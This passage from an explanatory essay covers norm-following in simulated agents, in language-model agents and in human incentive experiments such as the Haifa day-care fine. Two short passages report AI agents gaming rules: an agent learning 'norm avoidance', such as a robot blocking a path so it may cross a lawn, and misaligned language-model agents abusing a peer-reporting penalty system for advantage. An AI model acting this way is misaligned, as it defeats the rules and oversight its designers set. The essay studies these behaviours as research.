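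Conte and Castelfranchi had predicted this pattern, but much of it follows directly from the rules of the program. All the "normative" agents have the same 30% threshold, so they are bound to give up at about the same point. Internalisers carry on because they are programmed to stop considering punishment. The result for mixed groups is more informative. Internalisers can hold out against a few defectors but not a large number, and it is not obvious from the rules alone how many it takes to undermine them.

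It is also unclear whether an internaliser is acting from duty. Neumann (2010), in *Norm Internalisation in Human and Artificial Intelligence*, says that internalisation separates regulation by norms from coercion. EMIL-I-A frees the agent from coercion, but an agent that has stopped calculating might only be following a habit. Andrighetto and colleagues ask how duty differs from habit, yet in their program an internalised norm is an automatic response that the agent can switch off.

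By 2015, the group had moved EMIL-I-A into a simulated market where 50 agents asked one another for web services. Providing a service kept an agent busy for a while and earned it nothing. The two available norms were to always share and to share only when the quality would be high. During the run, the services' capacity and the agents' standards changed, so first one norm and then the other suited the market. Internalisers switched between the norms as conditions changed. The higher the ratio of internalisers to purely self-interested learners, the more requests succeeded.

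This second result is hard to interpret because populations with more internalisers also had more enforcement. The self-interested agents never punished anyone, and they gained nothing by sharing unless someone punished them for refusing. The internalisers punished others whatever they lost by doing so. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of internalisation from the effect of enforcement. A fairer test would have included agents that punish just as readily but never internalise anything.

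One finding from the market simulation supports the argument about recognition. If no agent knew the norms at the start, no agent ever recognised them, but if 10% knew them, the norms spread. In this program at least, agents needed someone to state the demand, and watching one another's behaviour was not enough.

### Constraint, payoff or prescription

Designers of artificial agents still have to decide what form a rule should take. One option is a hard constraint, like Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws, which removes some actions from the robot's choices. This guarantees obedience, but the designer must foresee every situation that matters. For example, a car that is unable to cross a red light can't make way for an ambulance behind it.

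A designer can also build the rule into a program's rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest numerical reward, and the designer subtracts a penalty whenever it breaks the rule. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, objects that this does not guarantee what the program has learned. Alcaraz also argues that an agent should not be able to trade an obligation against success at its task. For example, a delivery robot that loses 5 points for crossing a lawn will still cross it whenever the short cut earns more than 5.

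Alcaraz's own design puts compliance ahead of the task and adds a separate component that works out whether a norm applies in the circumstances. An agent may still learn to game the norms, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, for instance by creating an exception to a rule that stands in its way. A robot that is allowed to cross the lawn only when the path is blocked might learn to block the path. Conte and Castelfranchi would expect much the same of an agent that treats a norm as an obstacle to its own goals.

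Penalties also have to work in a population whose members may abuse them. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied agents run by language models in three simulated settings, including a shared fishery. The agents could report one another for breaking stated norms, and the penalty was removal from the competition. Misaligned agents exploited simple versions of this system to gain an advantage, even when nobody had trained or told them to. A version that tracked how reliable each agent's reports had been, and penalised repeated abuse increasingly heavily, was among the best two in 11 of 12 tests. Reputation had also helped in the 1998 study by Castelfranchi and colleagues, but that study assumed that agents never pass on false information.

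The remaining option is a prescription that the agent represents and can weigh. According to *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), such an agent should be able to identify the relevant norms, detect violations and decide whether to comply based on the consequences. These abilities overlap with the steps Marta went through in the bakery. Programmers used to have to write each norm in formal logic, but a language model can take it from an ordinary sentence. In *Norm mining, identification, and detection*, Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies of how agents detect, create and adapt norms. They found that existing methods still had trouble with scale, adaptability and real-world use, and recommended incorporating language models.

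Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested whether language models can work out a norm that nobody has told them. A newcomer enters a simulated café, shop or similar place with a hidden and arbitrary rule, such as queuing in a zigzag. If it breaks the rule, a red cross appears on it and it loses points. It has 200 steps to learn from its own penalties and from what happens to others. It then has to complete new tasks without a single violation.

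The best model, Claude Opus 5, did this in 55.3% of the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement learners for a million steps per norm, giving them points for the task and deducting points for each violation. The better version succeeded in 12.7% of tests, and in only 2.0% when the layout was new. Language models start with far more general knowledge, so this is not a clean comparison of prescriptions with payoffs. But it does suggest that an agent with an explicit belief about a rule can apply it in a new setting more easily than one that has only learned which moves gain or lose points.

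Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol could tell a regularity from a prescription. They took eight norms that the model had followed perfectly and made all the other agents share an irrelevant habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, although it no longer scored perfectly on two of the eight. It was much worse at learning from other agents' behaviour. In one run, its hypothesis was that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but revised the hypothesis only after it was penalised itself. The people in the study said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally.

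Neither Li and colleagues nor Ye and Steinhardt cite Conte, and neither experiment tests the 2001 prediction. In NormGym, a penalty immediately follows every violation, so the results show whether a model can recognise a norm, but not whether it would keep one when punishment became unlikely. The practical lesson for designers is to state a local rule outright rather than rely on penalties to teach it. The model must still weigh that rule against other considerations. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested language models on norms for everyday jobs such as cleaning and serving, and found that even the strongest models struggled when norms were implicit, vague or in conflict.

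## What experiments with people show about rewards and punishments

In the 2001 paper, Conte and Castelfranchi also argued that incentives influence people less than a model of rational decision would predict, and can even harm social learning and compliance with norms. They cited, among other works, a school experiment on what happens to children's interest in a game after a reward for playing it stops.

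### Rewards for playing games

In *Overjustification in a Token Economy*, Greene, Sternberg and Lepper (1976) tested the idea that a reward can give people an unneeded extra reason to do something they already like. A girl who enjoys puzzles and then earns prizes for doing them may conclude that she does them for the prizes, and lose interest when the prizes stop. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect.

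The experiment involved 44 fourth and fifth graders in two classrooms. For an hour a day, the children could choose among four maths games, such as shape puzzles and pegboards with rubber bands. For the first 13 school days, the researchers only recorded how long each child spent on each game. For the next 13, the children earned credit towards the school's certificates and trophies for every three hours they spent on certain "target" games. The researchers then stopped giving credit and kept recording for another 13 days.

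Each child belonged to one of four groups of 11. In one group, the targets were the two games each child had played most. In another, they were the two each child had played least, and in a third, the children picked their own two. The control group earned credit for all four games, so these children had no special reason to favour any. The table shows average minutes per day on the target games, with the control group's time on comparable games in brackets.

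| Target games | Before the credit | With the credit | After the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most played** | 19.3 (17.8) | 25.6 (15.0) | 14.7 (13.0) |
| **Chosen by the child** | 14.5 (13.8) | 21.9 (14.8) | 6.8 (16.1) |
| **Least played** | 6.7 (6.1) | 22.4 (10.6) | 3.5 (11.7) |

Children spent more time on their target games while they were earning credit for them. Afterwards, two of the three groups spent less than half as long on those games as the control children did. The exception was the group that had earned credit for its favourite games. This is odd, because overjustification should most reduce interest in activities that people already enjoy. Greene and colleagues could not tell whether the difference was real, because the control children's preferences had changed during the study.

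Total time on the four games hardly changed, so the children had switched between games and had not gone off the games altogether.

### The dispute over effect sizes

Conte and Castelfranchi also cited two papers from a dispute over meta-analyses of how common this effect is. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. In *The Debate about Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, Cameron and Pierce (1996) defended their earlier analysis of about 100 experiments, in which they had found only one harmful kind of reward, a tangible one that people expect and receive however well they perform. Once the reward stopped, people who had received it spent less free time on the task than people who had never been rewarded.

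The effect size was −0.26. This is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Cameron and Pierce estimated that this effect amounts to about 41 seconds less in an eight-minute free period.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, replied with an analysis of 128 experiments, and found more harm.

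| Kind of reward | Effect on free time later spent on the task |
|---|---|
| **Praise or other positive feedback** | +0.33 |
| **Tangible, unexpected** | +0.01 |
| **Tangible, for working on the task** | −0.40 |
| **Tangible, for doing the task well** | −0.28 |

By the same conversion, an effect of −0.40 is about 62 seconds in eight minutes. So both sides agreed that a reward just for taking part does some harm, but differed on how much. They disagreed more seriously about rewards for doing well. Cameron and Pierce found no reliable harm from such rewards and recommended them to teachers. Deci and colleagues found an average effect of −0.28, and −0.88 in six studies where some people got less than the full reward.

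Deci and colleagues object that Cameron and Pierce included some measurements taken while the reward was still on offer, when nobody can distinguish interest in the task from interest in the reward. This criticism seems especially strong. Cameron and Pierce also discarded about 20% of the results as outliers, compared with 4% in the later analysis, although they reported that this made little difference.

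The harm is clearest when people expect a tangible reward for something they already find interesting. In 11 studies that included both interesting and dull tasks, rewards reduced the free time people later spent on the interesting ones (an effect size of −0.68), but had no significant effect on the dull ones. Tangible rewards barely changed how interesting people said they found a task (−0.07). Praise can also do harm if it feels like an attempt at control, though only five studies tested this.

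*When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* reports that nearly all this research measured how long people persisted at simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing. People may do such tasks out of interest, but few pay a bus fare for that reason, so the results don't show how a fine would affect a passenger who pays out of duty.

### The day-care fine

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) comes closer to the question because it is a study of real fines. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late pickups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. From week 5 through week 16, six randomly chosen centres charged 10 shekels (under $3) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The fine was less than a babysitter earned in an hour. The averages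 below come from the study's published weekly counts.

| Late pickups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Weeks 1–4, before the fine** | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| **Weeks 5–8, with the fine** | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| **Weeks 9–16, with the fine** | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| **Weeks 17–20, after the fine** | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled where there was a fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and said they could not rule out either with their data.

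The better-known explanation is that the fine displaced a social norm. Parents had thought of a teacher who stayed late as doing them a kindness, and felt they shouldn't take advantage of it. The fine made her time look like a service with a price, so they used as much of it as they liked. Gneezy and Rustichini had to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity," to explain why parents kept coming late after the fine was removed.

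In the other explanation, the parents are perfectly rational and selfish. Their contract did not mention lateness, so they may have feared something drastic, such as losing their child's place. When the fine was introduced, they concluded that nothing worse would happen. Suppose, for illustration, that coming late is worth 30 shekels to a mother, and that she sees a 5% chance of losing a place she values at 1,000 shekels. Her expected loss is 50 shekels, so she comes on time. When she concludes that a fine of 10 shekels is the worst she faces, she starts coming late. After the fine ends, lateness costs her nothing, so she keeps coming late.

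Selfish parents would therefore behave as the real ones did in all three periods, so the Haifa study is weaker evidence against rational choice than its fame suggests. But it is evidence against treating a penalty as an extra cost that leaves everything else unchanged, because whichever explanation is right, the fine changed what parents believed about their situation.

Another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini is harder to explain by fear of something worse. They paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised an extra 0.10 shekels for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra.

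### Why incentives can backfire

Economists call it crowding out when a reward or penalty weakens a motive that people already had. In *Machiavelli's Mistake*, a book draft from 2014, the economist Samuel Bowles suggests that the cause may be what an incentive seems to reveal about whoever imposed it, rather than the incentive itself. People may think that person is greedy, wants to control them or doesn't trust them. An incentive can also send an unintended message, as in Haifa, where the message was that parents could be late as long as they paid.

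Bowles gives the example of Boston's fire commissioner, who ended unlimited paid sick leave in 2001 and docked the pay of firefighters who took more than 15 days. Ten times as many called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner then cancelled their holiday bonuses, and sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431 in a year. Bowles thinks many of them felt insulted. That is plausible, but there was no comparison group, and the firefighters may just have been retaliating in a labour dispute.

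Bowles expects that a large enough penalty would have worked in both Boston and Haifa. Fear of losing money would then have replaced the firefighters' pride in their job as their motive. But bravery, unlike sick days, is hard for a commissioner to measure and therefore hard to reward with pay.

When a French city later fined parents for late pickups, lateness fell, whereas it had risen in Haifa. The city had explained to parents how lateness affected the staff, and it based the fine on the parents' income and the length of the delay. This fits Bowles's view that the message matters. But one would also expect this result if the parents were selfish, because the city could exclude a child as a last resort, and so parents had no reason to think that a fine was the worst that could happen.

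### Punishment with and without a message

To separate these effects, an experiment has to vary the message and the penalty independently. Andrighetto, Brandts, Conte and colleagues (2013) did this in *Punish and Voice* with 144 students at the University of Valencia. The students played in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. Each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The group gained from each contribution, but a player could do better by keeping the tokens and sharing in what the others put in. After each round, everyone saw each member's contribution.

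In rounds 11 to 20, players also had a chance to respond to one another:

- In 12 groups, they could assign punishment points. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the punished player 3.
- In another 12 groups, they could send a free message, "One should contribute X". They filled in the amount and chose one of three reasons: it would make everyone better off, it was what one should do, or there would be consequences otherwise.
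- In the remaining 12 groups, they could do both.

Nobody could punish or send messages in the last ten rounds. The table gives the average contribution per player.

| | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Message only** | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| **Punishment only** | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| **Both** | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

Groups that could both reward and punish contributed the most and rarely punished. Their members assigned an average of 0.16 punishment points, compared with 1.24 in groups that could only punish. They also earned 31% more than the punishment-only groups in rounds 11 to 20.

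The difference between these two sets of groups may not be entirely due to the messages. In the first ten rounds, before anyone could punish, the punishment-only groups were already contributing 2 tokens less. Andrighetto and colleagues found no significant difference between the treatments at that stage, but 2 tokens is about half of the later gap of 3.8. Contributions rose from their starting levels by 1.6 tokens with messages alone, 4.4 with punishment alone and 6.2 with both. Punishment clearly helped, as it usually does in cooperation experiments. Adding messages made the most difference to how much punishment the groups needed and to what happened after punishment stopped, when only the groups that had used both stayed above their starting level.

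Messages alone did not change anyone's payoff, so players who cared only about their payoffs had no direct reason to act on them. Contributions fell during the first ten rounds and recovered when messages became possible, but the improvement did not last. This supports Conte's view that people respond to a stated demand as well as to its effect on their payoffs.

Still, the players may not have been responding to a sense of duty. The message named an amount, which could help a group agree on a target even if no one felt obliged to meet it. In the groups that could also punish, players relied mainly on the reason that everyone would be better off. A treatment in which players could suggest an amount without saying "should" would have helped separate the effect of duty from that of coordination. Combining communication with punishment doesn't always work best, either. Andrighetto and colleagues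 mention an earlier experiment by Marco Janssen and others in which cooperation lasted longer after communication alone.

The 2013 paper also includes a simulation of the experiment. Each simulated player has an individual drive, which favours whatever has paid best, and a normative drive, which strengthens as the norm becomes more salient. Messages make the norm salient, and punishment keeps it salient when players see others break it. The simulation reproduced the main differences between the treatments, although cooperation fell faster than it had among the students once punishment and messages ended. The simulation offers a possible explanation of why punishment and messages work well together, but a model in which messages only changed what players expected of one another might also fit the results.

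*Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*, an earlier paper from 2011 by Villatoro, Andrighetto, Conte and colleagues, used a simulation to compare punishment alone with punishment that carries a normative message. Adding the message cut the total cost of punishment from 24.4 units per step to 7.9. Cooperation also survived the arrival of up to 200 free riders, while 100 were enough to destroy it under punishment alone. But the program assumes that a punishment with a message raises the norm's salience three times as much as one without. The researchers based such weights on joint work with experimental economists. The simulation therefore shows what happens if messages matter that much, but is not independent evidence that they do.

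### From people to artificial agents

These findings about people do not automatically apply to artificial agents. Bowles notes that if people were as selfish as economic models assume, incentives would have nothing to crowd out. The same is true of a program that only maximises its reward, because it has no sense of duty for a penalty to damage. The program might still learn from a small fine that nothing worse will follow, as the parents in Haifa may have done.

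A penalty's effect on a normative agent depends on how the designer makes the agent interpret it. In the 2011 simulation, a norm's salience rises whenever an agent imposes, receives or observes a punishment. Punishment can therefore only strengthen these agents' normative motive, whereas the 2001 paper warned that incentives can make people comply less. To reproduce that effect, a programmer would have to let agents treat some penalties as a price for breaking the norm.
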